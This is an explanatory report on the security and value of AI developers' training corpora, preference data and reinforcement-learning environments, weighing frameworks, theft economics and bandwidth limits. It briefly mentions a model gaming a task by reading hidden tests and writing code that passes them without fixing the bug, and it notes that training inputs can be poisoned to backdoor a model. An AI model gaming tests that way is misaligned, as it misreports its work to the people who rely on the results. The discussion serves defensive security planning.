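# Protecting training data, preference data and reinforcement-learning environments at AI developers

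## What are these assets, and how do they differ from model weights?

A large language model is a program that produces text, computer code or actions by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Training stores what the model learns in its weights, a file of billions of numbers. Much of the published work on security at AI developers concerns the theft of that file. But developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek also hold the material they used to produce the weights: enormous collections of text, records of what people thought of the model's answers, and simulated workplaces in which they train the model. A rival might want this material too, though how much it would gain is a separate question from how much the developer spent. A leak could also cause legal harm, which is a separate matter again, because some of the material contains other people's copyrighted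 work or personal information.

Companies usually limit what they disclose about their datasets, including how they acquire and process them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But in *Olmo 3* (2025), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, documented and released the data for every stage of training a family of models. This section uses their inventory as a guide to the files that a commercial developer is likely to hold. As a running example, suppose that a developer wants its model to repair a small calendar program that skips 29 February.

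### From raw text to a finished model

Training begins with the pretraining corpus, the body of text, code and other media from which a model first learns to predict what comes next. Engineers count it in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. Ettinger and colleagues started with a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned source text and trained their model on a mix of about 6 trillion drawn from it. Anyone who holds the mix can see which sources the team kept, how much of each it used and which documents it repeated. The programs that removed duplicates and the recipes that set the proportions are separate files, much smaller than the text. Two shorter training stages followed, one on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and the other on long documents, many of them scientific papers.

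A commercial corpus has a similar outline. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. The company collected web pages with its own crawler, licensed some datasets from rights holders and obtained others privately from third parties. It also used chats from users who allow this, records of its employees' use of internal models, text written by other models, and physical texts it had acquired. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a technical document published with the model, Anthropic adds that it cleans such data by removing duplicates and by classification. If the calendar program is open source, its code, including the bug, is probably somewhere in a corpus like this.

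A pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably do what someone asks. The later stages of training, called post-training, turn it into a useful assistant or agent through reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on examples. A fine-tuning example pairs a request with a good response, such as a bug report for the calendar program and the corrected code. The Olmo 3 recipe for an instruction-following model uses 2.1 million of these examples, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that followed the recipe. About 300,000 come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, while the institute assembled other parts itself. A single file can therefore contain both publicly available data and data that is not.

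Preference data consists of records of which of two or more model answers a person or another model judged better. For example, a software engineer might compare two working repairs to the calendar program, one that changes three lines and one that rewrites half the file, and pick the shorter one. The record would hold the request, both answers and the choice.

Developers can use such records in two ways. The first is to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then use reinforcement learning to train the main model to produce answers that score higher. In the standard method, if r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the reward model's predicted probability that a judge prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The resulting reward model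 is also a file of weights, and anyone who copies it can run it. The second way is to train the main model directly towards the preferred answers, without a separate reward model. The Olmo 3 recipe does this with 150,000 pairs.

Many of the people who produce these judgements work outside the developer. Anthropic engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Such companies are data vendors, which supply developers with human judgements, expert-written examples or simulated tasks. Some of the work requires considerable expertise. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were offering a civil rights attorney $400 an hour. Vendors such as Mercor also place doctors and engineers. San Francisco-based Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and hopes to gain Chinese model developers as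 clients, according to two people quoted anonymously in The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

### The coding task, file by file

In the last stage of training, reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns by acting in an RL environment, a simulated workplace such as a code repository or a copy of a website. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs for the research institute Epoch AI, define an environment by the actions the model can take and the surroundings that determine what those actions do. A task is one assignment inside the environment, and it consists of an instruction and a grader. The grader is the test, script or judging model that decides how well the model did, and a rubric is a written scoring guide for the grader. An imitation spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks,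 while a coding environment often contains just one.

Harbor, a framework for running such tasks, keeps each of them in a folder, whose layout Harbor's *Overview* sets out. For the calendar program the folder would contain:

- an instruction, for example "The calendar skips 29 February. Fix this without breaking other programs that use it";
- a configuration file, with settings such as the time limit;
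- a specification for building a container, a sealed-off virtual computer that holds the repository and the software it needs;
- a reference solution, meaning a repair that works;
- the tests, with a script that runs them and writes a number, the reward, to a file.

The model has access to the instruction and the container's contents. It should not have access to the solution or the tests, because a model that can read the tests can write code that passes them without fixing the calendar. Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* gives this as a reason for the layout, which prevents the common error of copying tests into the container. *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a set of robot-control tasks in the same format, goes further by running the grading code in a separate container.

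Someone also has to check that the grader works. *FACET* (2026) describes a system that generates tasks automatically and runs each task's tests first on the untouched repository, which must score 0, and then on the reference solution in a fresh container, which must score 1. If either check fails, the system looks for the fault in the instruction, environment, solution or tests, repairs it and tries again, for up to five rounds. A finished task is therefore the product of some trial and error that its few files don't show.

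Developers then use the same folder for training. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the training loop at DeepSeek. The current model works in the container, reading files, running commands and making changes. The training software scores the attempt, for instance by the share of tests that pass. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely, and the cycle repeats. Each attempt produces a trace, which is a record of the model's reasoning, actions and results. Barber and Denain report that developers can fine-tune models on successful traces. An environment therefore generates new training data for as long as it runs.

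A large developer can have a great deal of this material. One unit of DeepSeek's platform, with nearly 160 machines, manages petabytes of container images and runs about 3 million containers and similar sandboxes on a typical day. Building so many environments by hand is impractical, so DeepSeek has AI agents build them. The agents that build environments and the agents that train in them use separate accounts, and DeepSeek removes leftover data before packaging an environment so that it doesn't include reference answers.

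Outside companies hold many of these files too. Specialist start-ups build environments, older data vendors now sell them, and software companies sometimes help build environments around their own products. Mercor bought one of the start-ups, Deeptune, in July 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, 2026). Some vendors sell the same environment to several developers, unless one developer pays extra for exclusivity. Developers have recently brought more of the work in-house. Barber and Denain report that one reason is to keep training priorities confidential.

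### Running weights, and training on data

Weights and data differ most in what a thief can do with them immediately. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American policy research organisation RAND, lists only two prerequisites for using stolen weights. One is the computing power to answer prompts, which RAND estimated to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens for the models of that time. The other is the architecture, the arrangement of calculations that use the weights, which a thief might infer from the weights themselves.

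Preference data, unlike model weights, cannot be run directly. Whoever obtains it must first train a model on it, which takes a cluster of specialised chips and people who know how to use one. Olmo 3 gives an idea of the minimum resources needed, since anyone can download its data for free. Training its larger model, which has 32 billion weights, took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, excluding the research that went into the training recipe. The largest commercial models cost far more. For example, RAND cites a reported $78 million for training GPT-4.

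The barrier is higher for some assets than for others. Of those 56 days, pretraining and the two shorter stages after it took about 47, and post-training took about nine, even though the team ran each post-training step several times. A rival can also skip pretraining by starting from an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. Stolen fine-tuning examples would therefore be useful to many more organisations than a stolen pretraining corpus. RL environments probably fall in between, because reinforcement learning on long tasks also requires infrastructure for running thousands of containers at once.

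However, data can outlast any single model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND report, contrasts stolen weights with stolen training methods. Weights give a thief one finished model immediately, whereas a method is useful only to someone with the compute, data and talent to apply it. A thief who lacks these could sell the method to someone who has them, and its benefits can then carry over to each later generation of models. Much of this reasoning extends to datasets and environments, which a rival could also use in more than one training run.

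The assets also differ in size and handling, which affects how a developer can guard them. RAND considers the size of frontier weights, which run to terabytes, an advantage for the defender because copying that much data is easier to notice or prevent. A pretraining corpus has the same advantage, since 6 trillion tokens at roughly four bytes each come to about 24 terabytes. Preference data lacks it, since 150,000 pairs would fill only 1.5 gigabytes even at a generous ten kilobytes each. The text files of the calendar task would fit in an email. RAND also notes that most uses of weights do not require anyone to read them in full, so a developer can place them behind an interface that resists copying. But the engineer who compares two repairs has to see both. Where a vendor wrote the hidden tests, the vendor had a copy before the developer did.

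### What the main security frameworks cover

Security specialists distinguish three aims. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read an asset. Integrity means that nobody has altered it without permission. Availability means that the people who need it can use it at the time. In the calendar task, a rival who copies the hidden tests breaches confidentiality, an intruder who edits them so that a faulty repair passes breaches integrity, and an attacker who deletes the container images breaches availability. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) applies confidentiality and integrity to AI systems in general. There, confidentiality concerns the privacy of training data and users' data, and integrity includes protection against tampering with training data, the model or its answers.

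RAND's 2024 report covers only the confidentiality of weights. It describes the secrecy of training data, architecture and source code as crucial to a system's security but outside its scope. RAND excludes training data partly because developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, and so have less exclusive control over it. That reasoning fits a corpus of web pages, but it fits less well with judgements that a developer commissioned for its own use, or with hidden tests that its own engineers wrote. RAND also wrote the report before OpenAI released o1, the model from which Barber and Denain date the present wave of reinforcement learning, so few of today's environments can have existed then. A reward model is made of weights, so the report could cover it, but only if its owner judged those weights critical.

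The July 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues covers what it terms algorithmic insights, meaning techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These include new ways of cleaning or curating data at scale, but the report expressly excludes "model weights and raw datasets". For Olmo 3, the definition would include the deduplication software and mixing recipes but not the 6-trillion-token mix they produced. The mix would be excluded even if curation means it is no longer raw, because the sentence before the quoted one excludes data in general, along with compute, as an input to training. RL environments are harder to classify. A developer could defend treating them as data, because the repository and the instruction look like data, or as insights, because the grader is code and the report's definition includes practical implementations of know-how.

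The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from March 2026, lists as critical assets the most capable models; research and software that could help an adversary build comparable ones; the models' outputs; and "inputs (which could be used to poison or backdoor)". SL5 is the highest of RAND's five security levels, which rank defences by how capable an attacker they should withstand. The draft sets confidentiality, integrity and availability as objectives for all these assets, but the parenthesis shows that the main worry about inputs is that somebody will plant harmful material in the data. The draft's controls on data therefore require outside data to stay in a separate staging area until it has passed automated screening, with people reviewing whatever the screening flags. The draft explicitly applies this to training datasets and evaluation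 data, as possible carriers of an attack. It reserves its strictest isolation for systems with direct access to weights.

The SL5 draft would give datasets some protection. The network it describes has no outside connection and is meant for training as well as for storing models, so a dataset kept there would benefit from the same walls and guards. Graders might also qualify as "AI research and software". The draft is only version 0.1 and is limited to measures that take years to prepare. Still, the hidden tests of the calendar task have no clear place in the three texts. The 2024 report leaves them out, the 2026 report can be read either way, and the SL5 draft treats them mainly as something to inspect on arrival. The same is largely true of preference data, except that the 2026 report excludes it more clearly. The frameworks cover datasets and environments only partly, and the largest gap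 is in how secret each needs to be.

Broader documents mention data but don't settle that question. A draft cybersecurity profile for AI from the US standards agency NIST covers data pipelines alongside models and infrastructure, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what mattered most. The fourth of the ten priorities is hardware that protects weights, code and data during computation. The eighth is a tamper-resistant module for weights alone, but none of the ten is specific to training data.

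## How can one estimate what a thief would gain?

The cost of the cheapest lawful substitute limits what a thief gains, whatever the owner paid. Suppose a developer pays experts $10 million to compare repairs to programs like the calendar, and a rival copies the records. If the rival could have commissioned equally good comparisons for $4 million, the theft saved it at most $4 million and some time. The substitute may also be a public dataset, a purchase from a data vendor, the rival's own work or, where the terms of use allow it, the answers of another company's model.

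A simple formula helps to organise the estimate:

G = f × s × r × (C + T) + I

G is the thief's gain in dollars, and the other letters stand for the following:

- C is the money the thief saves by not acquiring the cheapest lawful substitute. If the substitute would cost more than it is worth to the thief, C is the lower figure, because the thief would never have bought it.
- T is the value of the time saved, meaning the months of delay avoided multiplied by what a month is worth to the thief.
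- I is the value of what the asset reveals about the owner's plans.
- f, for fit, is the share of the asset's usefulness that survives the move to the thief's own model.
- s, for shelf life, is the share that remains by the time the thief can use the asset.
- r, for resources, is the share that the thief can exploit with the chips and staff it has.

C and T together make up the replacement cost. The last three terms are fractions between 0 and 1. They don't apply to I because a rival can learn from an asset without training on it.

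Suppose, using invented figures, that the rival saves $4 million and two months, and values each month at $1 million. Half of the comparisons suit its model (f = 0.5), they lose a fifth of their usefulness before it trains on them (s = 0.8), and it has all the chips and staff it needs (r = 1). It also learns something about the owner's plans that it would have paid $500,000 to know. The gain is 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 × ($4 million + $2 million) + $0.5 million, or $2.9 million. Now suppose that an equally good dataset is already free to download and takes $200,000 to clean. The theft then saves the rival only $200,000 and almost no time, so the gain falls to $580,000, most of which is the value of the information about the owner's plans.

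The formula is an aid to reasoning, not an established measure. Most of its terms require judgement, and errors in the three fractions multiply. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not try to quantify the impact of stealing a particular training method, and leave each organisation to decide which of its methods are sensitive. But the formula shows which facts would change an estimate. The first step is usually to look for a substitute.

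### Choosing values for the terms

C should include the failed experiments that the rival would otherwise have to run. DeepSeek, for example, reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, this excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data, and analysts have put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million, though that hardware was presumably used for much else too. Still, making a finished product can cost far less than finding out what to make, and a finished data mix also reflects the results of many experiments. Stealing it saves a rival only the experiments whose results have not been published.

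Developers evidently believe that the quantity I can be large. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any post-training. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing it "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but considered shared safety measures more urgent. A folder of training tasks can be much more specific than these summary figures. For example, a thousand tasks about hospital billing would suggest that the owner is planning a product for hospitals.

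A stolen data recipe may suit the thief poorly because the thief trains at a different scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers, in which a change of architecture makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A data recipe could behave the same way, in which case a small company that stole one from a large company would get much less out of it than the owner did.

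If a thief cannot train models and can only resell the files, r is zero. It is harder to estimate r for a thief that can train models but is short of researchers or compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a shortage of either researchers or chips limits how useful the other is, and uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under that model, a developer with as many researchers as a competitor but a tenth of its compute for experiments would progress at about 35% of the competitor's speed (0.1^0.45). The exponents describe research in general, not the use of a stolen file, so 0.35 is at best a starting point for estimating r.

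Recent disclosures suggest that a lack of compute would keep fewer thieves from benefiting than outsiders had assumed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, says this total includes post-training and raises the concern that developers with unmonitored chips could soon use published methods dangerously. One reply points out that the largest models may have used more, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the models. The figure is for single training runs and excludes the experiments that precede them.

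### The thief's gain and the owner's loss

A thief who copies a dataset leaves the original in place, so the owner of the $10 million comparisons can keep using them. The owner mainly loses its advantage over competitors, and perhaps sales. Sherman (2025) adds in the Atlantic Council paper *Securing data in the AI supply chain* that leaks and trade secret theft can slow a company's own work.

The owner's loss can be much larger or smaller than the thief's gain. A rival that sells in a different market might gain $2.9 million while costing the owner almost nothing. If the thief posts the files online, all the owner's rivals can get them, so none gains much over the others, but the owner loses its advantage over all of them. A thief with no chips might gain nothing from stolen private conversations, even though the leak exposes the owner to lawsuits. That legal harm needs a separate estimate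 because it depends on whose words are in the files, not on how well a model could learn from them.

### Which of RAND's properties apply to datasets?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a training method, or insight, by six properties. Size, access, medium and observability affect how easily it leaks. Transferability and shelf life, which correspond to f and s in the formula, affect how much an adversary would want it. The list was designed for know-how, so each property needs some adjustment to apply to data.

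For an insight, size means complexity. Participants in RAND's expert workshop said that even some of the most transformative ideas, such as the attention mechanism in today's language models, are compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A dataset with hundreds of thousands of comparisons is too large to pass on by speech and has to be taken as a file, so its size is naturally measured in bytes. Access concerns who needs to work with the insight, and RAND generally considers the risk higher when more people do. For datasets, the number of people can be misleading, because a contractor who compares two repairs sees one record, while an engineer who runs the training job may be able to copy them all.

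Data takes a simpler form than a training recipe, which can exist as code, as a document and in its developers' memories. That variety is one reason RAND does not match particular defences to particular kinds of insight. A dataset consists of files, so an owner that knows where all the copies are, including those at vendors, can choose defences to suit them.

Observability is the extent to which outsiders can infer an insight from a system's behaviour. Data can be more observable than one might expect. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) induced open-weight models to produce close copies of examples from their post-training. The technique requires more control over the model than users of closed models normally have. Where the technique works, it reduces the gain from theft, because a rival that can easily recover the data from outside has less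 reason to break in.

Plain text transfers well because it can train almost any language model, while records tied to one model's behaviour transfer less well. According to RAND, an insight's shelf life depends on how soon better methods supersede it and how soon someone else discovers it independently, and can range from weeks to years. For a dataset, the equivalent of independent discovery is someone else publishing or selling something just as good.

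### What a limit on outbound traffic can protect

Size is the easiest of the six properties to quantify. Barbero and colleagues list the sizes of the datasets for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. They give the two largest in terabytes (TB) and the others only as numbers of records, for which the table assumes a generous 10,000 bytes per record. A connection of 1 gigabit per second carries 125 million bytes per second, ignoring overheads. The last column assumes that the owner lets no more than 61 gigabytes (GB) a day leave its network, a limit chosen so that the pretraining mix would take a year to transfer.

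| OLMo 2 dataset | Size | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Time at 61 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining mix | 22.4 TB | 50 hours | 1 year |
| Mid-training mix | 5.14 TB | 11 hours | 12 weeks |
| Fine-tuning examples (939,000) | 9.4 GB | 75 seconds | 3.7 hours |
| Preference pairs (378,000) | 3.8 GB | 30 seconds | 1.5 hours |
| Reinforcement-learning items (29,900) | 0.3 GB | 2.4 seconds | 7 minutes |

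The owner would have to cut the limit to about 10 megabytes a day to make the transfer of the preference pairs take a year, and to less than one megabyte a day for the reinforcement-learning items. Ordinary email would exceed such limits. The assumed record length makes little difference, because at 100,000 bytes per record the preference pairs would still cross the unrestricted connection in five minutes. Compression doesn't change the comparison either, since it shrinks every kind of text. If it reduced the pretraining mix to a third of its size, the transfer would still take about 17 hours, which would give the owner some time to notice.

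The newer Olmo 3 shows the same contrast. Its pretraining mix, about 24 TB, would take 53 hours to transfer, while the 150,000 preference pairs in its instruction-following recipe would take 12 seconds. At four bytes per token, Anthropic's corpus of more than 10 trillion tokens would take almost four days, not counting any images.

Environments with containers are a partial exception, because a petabyte of container images would take three months to transfer. But much of a typical image is public software, which a thief can download by following the container's specification. The thief cannot find the instruction, the tests and the reference solution elsewhere, but these are small. A limit on traffic also does little to protect a corpus's mixing recipe.

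### How much progress comes from data?

Another way to value a stolen dataset would be to estimate what share of AI progress comes from data and assume the thief gains that share of the owner's lead. The available estimates can't support this, partly because they disagree and partly because few measure data's contribution separately.

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities over the past few years, though compute remained perhaps the most important resource for AI research. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post, explains that developers need compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms make training about three times as efficient each year while the compute for frontier models grows about fivefold. Together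 these give a fifteenfold increase, of which algorithms account for about 40% on a logarithmic scale.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give compute much more of the credit. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + b × log(c) + period effect + company effect + remainder

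Here y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and c is its training compute. The period effect captures progress that all developers share, and the company effect captures a developer's own advantage. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance, but among smaller models some developers were up to 61 times as efficient with compute as others.

Data appears in more than one term of this equation. Mertens and colleagues count high-quality datasets towards the company effect, along with fine-tuning methods, teacher models and good engineering. They count the quantity of data as compute, because they calculate c as 6 × parameters × tokens, where the parameters are the numbers in the weights. A developer that doubled its training corpus would appear to have doubled its compute. The result is therefore only weak evidence that data matters little, even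 at the frontier.

The sample also ends before early 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling about seven times faster than it had from 2022 to 2025, according to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). And pretraining loss doesn't measure the effect of later training. In the figures that 机器之心 reproduces from Kaplan's post, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, but on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, o1 scores 142.5 and GPT-4o scores 127. GPT-4.5 has a better loss than either but scores only 137. Most of o1's advantage over GPT-4o must therefore come from later stages, where the tasks, the training methods and the amount of compute could all have changed together.

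Even with complete records, some of the credit would be hard to assign. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits grow with scale. The first is the Transformer, the architecture of today's language models, and the second is a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Their apparent contribution therefore depends on the size of the training run used to measure it. The second innovation is also partly about data, although it counts as an algorithm. Synthetic data is hard to classify too, because developers use compute to make it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that Meta's Llama models became five times as compute-efficient each year, with a 95% interval from 2 to 10, and warns that synthetic data and distillation may distort the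 relationship between compute and capabilities.

Outsiders also lack much of the evidence. The evaluator METR had unusually extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50%, assuming Anthropic also expanded its research compute to keep up with its faster researchers.

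## What would a rival gain from a stolen pretraining corpus?

Much of the text in a commercial developer's pretraining corpus comes from the web, and a rival can get many of the same pages from Common Crawl, a free public archive. The raw pages are therefore worth very little. The developer adds value by discarding poor pages, removing duplicates and choosing how much of each source to use. It may also pay for computing power to generate synthetic text with other models. The rest of the corpus is harder to replace: private code, conversations with users, and books and archives that the developer bought, licensed or scanned.

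### From web crawl to training mix

For the Olmo 3 corpus, Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Their programs removed spam and adult sites, as well as pages that were very short or very long, full of symbols or repetition, or not in English. This left 38.8 billion documents, about 15%.

The team then removed duplicates in three steps. First, it computed a fingerprint of each document's text and deleted exact copies, which left 12.8 billion documents. Second, it looked for near-copies, such as one article about leap years on ten websites with different footers. It used a technique called MinHash to find likely matches with little computation, then checked each pair's Jaccard similarity, which is the number of text fragments the two documents share divided by the number that appear in either. It kept the most recent document in each group. Third,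 it cut long passages that recur across the web, such as menus, which removed 14% of the remaining text. This left 9.7 billion documents, or about 8 trillion tokens. Small classifiers then sorted these into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality.

Mixing determines how much of each group the model sees. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the method they developed for Olmo 3. They train a swarm of tiny models, each with 30 million parameters, on different proportions of the sources. They then test every model on dozens of tasks and fit an equation for each task:

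f(p) = c + exp(A · p)

Here p is the list of proportions, f(p) is the predicted error on the task, and c and A are numbers fitted to the results. A solver looks for the proportions with the lowest average predicted error. It also applies a penalty for straying far from the sources' natural proportions, because the predictions are imperfect, and a limit on repetition:

p_j ≤ k × N_j / R

In this limit, p_j is source j's share of the mix, N_j is the number of tokens available from it, R is the length of the training run in tokens, and k is the maximum number of times the model may see the same text. If code makes up 5% of a pool that is just large enough for the run, a mix with 40% code would repeat it eight times. Finally, Ettinger and colleagues favoured the better pages within each topic. In one example, they discarded the bottom 40% and repeated the top 5% seven times.

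### The same model trained on different data

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much all this work improves a model. In *CuraWeb*, they trained five models with 3 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each, changing only the corpus. Four of the corpora were public and the fifth was their own. The table gives the average score on ten tests, along with the scores on two of them, MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

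| Corpus | Average (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 44.26 | 28.02 | 3.64 |
| Dolma 3 (from Olmo 3) | 45.30 | 40.56 | 3.80 |
| Nemotron-CC | 45.73 | 36.25 | 2.56 |
| DCLM | 46.25 | 39.15 | 3.72 |
| CuraWeb | 48.07 | 47.16 | 8.19 |

The public corpora differ by only two points on average, and CuraWeb leads the best of them by 1.8 points, or 1.95 after a trillion tokens. Scores on individual skills vary much more. On MMLU, the FineWeb-Edu model did barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. Part of the improvement may come from a few filtering thresholds. A common rule discards a page if letters make up less than 80% of its characters, which eliminates many pages of formulas. Li and colleagues lowered this threshold to 26% and relaxed or dropped several other rules. Their rules kept 34.2 billion documents, while the usual ones would have kept 12.7 billion.

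Synthetic text can make a larger difference. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, usually half original web pages and half pages that another model had rewritten. Training on DCLM alone gave an average score of 13.8 across 12 tests. A high-quality selection from FineWeb, another public corpus, gave 11.8 alone, but 15.3 when half of it was replaced with pages rewritten as mathematics problems with solutions. The best version of their final dataset, FinePhrase, gave 17.2. The wording of the rewriting prompt mattered more than the size of the rewriting model, and a model with 27 billion parameters produced slightly less useful text than one with 1 billion. But some of the gain may reflect the format of the tests. Training on pages rewritten as tables beat DCLM by 18.7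 points on one reading-comprehension test but did worse than DCLM on a common-sense test.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of the proportions alone. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on their best mix needed about 20,000 steps to match the same model trained for 61,000 steps on the natural proportions. But a competent rival would not use the natural proportions, so this threefold gain in efficiency is closer to an upper limit than to a typical benefit of theft.

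Other comparisons found little or no difference. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compared real web text, synthetic rewrites of it and a mixture of the two in a later stage of training. All three raised the model's average score from 37.3% to about 44%, with final scores within 0.2 points of each other. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) compared two corpora and found that one gave better results for judging whether sentences are acceptable, while the other gave better results for keeping track of a changing situation. The models in all these experiments are small by commercial standards, and a data recipe's advantage may grow or shrink with scale.

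### What a rival can download or buy

Open pretraining datasets are large enough for serious projects. In February 2024, *Dolma* introduced an open corpus of three trillion tokens. Its successor, the source pool for Olmo 3, has nine trillion. Nvidia also publishes a large family of datasets, Nemotron-CC, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes an update that added more than 2.5 trillion tokens. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports a first training phase of about 20 trillion tokens, including repeats, with most of the web text taken from Nemotron-CC. For comparison, Anthropic discloses more than 10 trillion tokens of text for Claude Opus 5.

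A rival can also pay someone to make a corpus. DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for a 20-trillion-token mix, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Niklaus and colleagues' small rewriting model generated about 33 million tokens per hour on an Nvidia H100 chip. At that speed, and at the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume for an H100, 8 trillion tokens would cost roughly $480,000. An earlier project that used a model with 70 billion parameters generated only 1.1 million tokens an hour, which would raise the cost to around $14 million. Stealing the finished text would save a rival an amount in this range, plus its engineers' time.

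Free datasets sometimes come with conditions. *EngGPT2* (2026) notes that anyone who distributes a model trained on one of Nvidia's synthetic datasets must follow the licences of the Qwen and DeepSeek models used in generating it. Such conditions make free datasets a slightly less attractive lawful substitute for a stolen corpus. But ignoring a licence is much easier than stealing a corpus, and a rival willing to steal would presumably be willing to ignore the licence too.

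Test scores are only a loose guide to how public text compares in quality with the text companies keep secret, because the models differ in more than their data. Before post-training, the larger Olmo 3 model scored 61.9 on a group of mathematics tests, while Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model of the same size, whose training data is secret, scored 64.7. Qwen 2.5 led by more in code (48.3 against 39.7) and multiple-choice science questions (82.2 against 74.5), but Olmo 3 was well ahead at answering questions in its own words (79.8 against 68.5).

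### Is the recipe worth more than the terabytes?

The recipe is a set of small files: filter settings, deduplication code, prompts for rewriting and a list of proportions. A rival that has it can often produce the data for itself. Ettinger and colleagues did this lawfully when they wanted three public datasets whose licences were too restrictive. They applied the published methods to openly available sources, using different models to do the rewriting, and tested the originals and the copies in short training runs:

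- The original mathematics dataset, SwallowMath, raised the score on a test called MATH by 16.0 points, and the copy raised it by 18.5.
- A second mathematics dataset raised it by 7.0 points, and the copy by 8.0.
- The original code dataset raised a programming score by 10.3 points, but the copy raised it by only 5.0 in a run of similar length. A longer run, with two and a half times as much of the copied data, achieved 13.5.

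The runs were not perfectly matched, since the first copy had more tokens than its original. Still, in two cases out of three, the recipe was about as good as the original data. A rival could also apply the recipe to next year's web pages, which a stolen corpus does not contain. Having the recipe would also spare the rival many failed attempts. For the mathematics part of one training stage, Ettinger and colleagues considered 25 sources in 80 test runs and kept five.

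The main argument against the recipe's value is that a capable rival can easily find an equally good one. Chen and colleagues found their best mix by training 272 tiny models, which by the usual estimate took about a quarter of the computation of a single billion-parameter test run. *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) describes an AI system that designs the filtering strategy. Models trained on the resulting corpus scored 1.7 points higher on average than models trained on DCLM, which dates from 2024. Li and colleagues have also surpassed DCLM, as have Niklaus and colleagues, although each team was testing its own product. A secret recipe for web text may therefore keep its advantage for only a year or two.

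Even at the same scale, a stolen recipe may suit the thief badly because it reflects the owner's sources and goals. When Ettinger and colleagues gave more weight to coding tests, their method produced different proportions of data. Anyone who holds the finished corpus can work out much of the recipe by counting how much text comes from each site and how often each document appears, but they can't tell which alternatives the owner rejected.

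Developers seem to value secrecy about the composition of their training data. Popular AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that xAI asked a US appeals court in November 2026 to stop California from enforcing a disclosure law against it, even though the law requires only high-level summaries of training data. But a company can have other reasons for resisting such a law.

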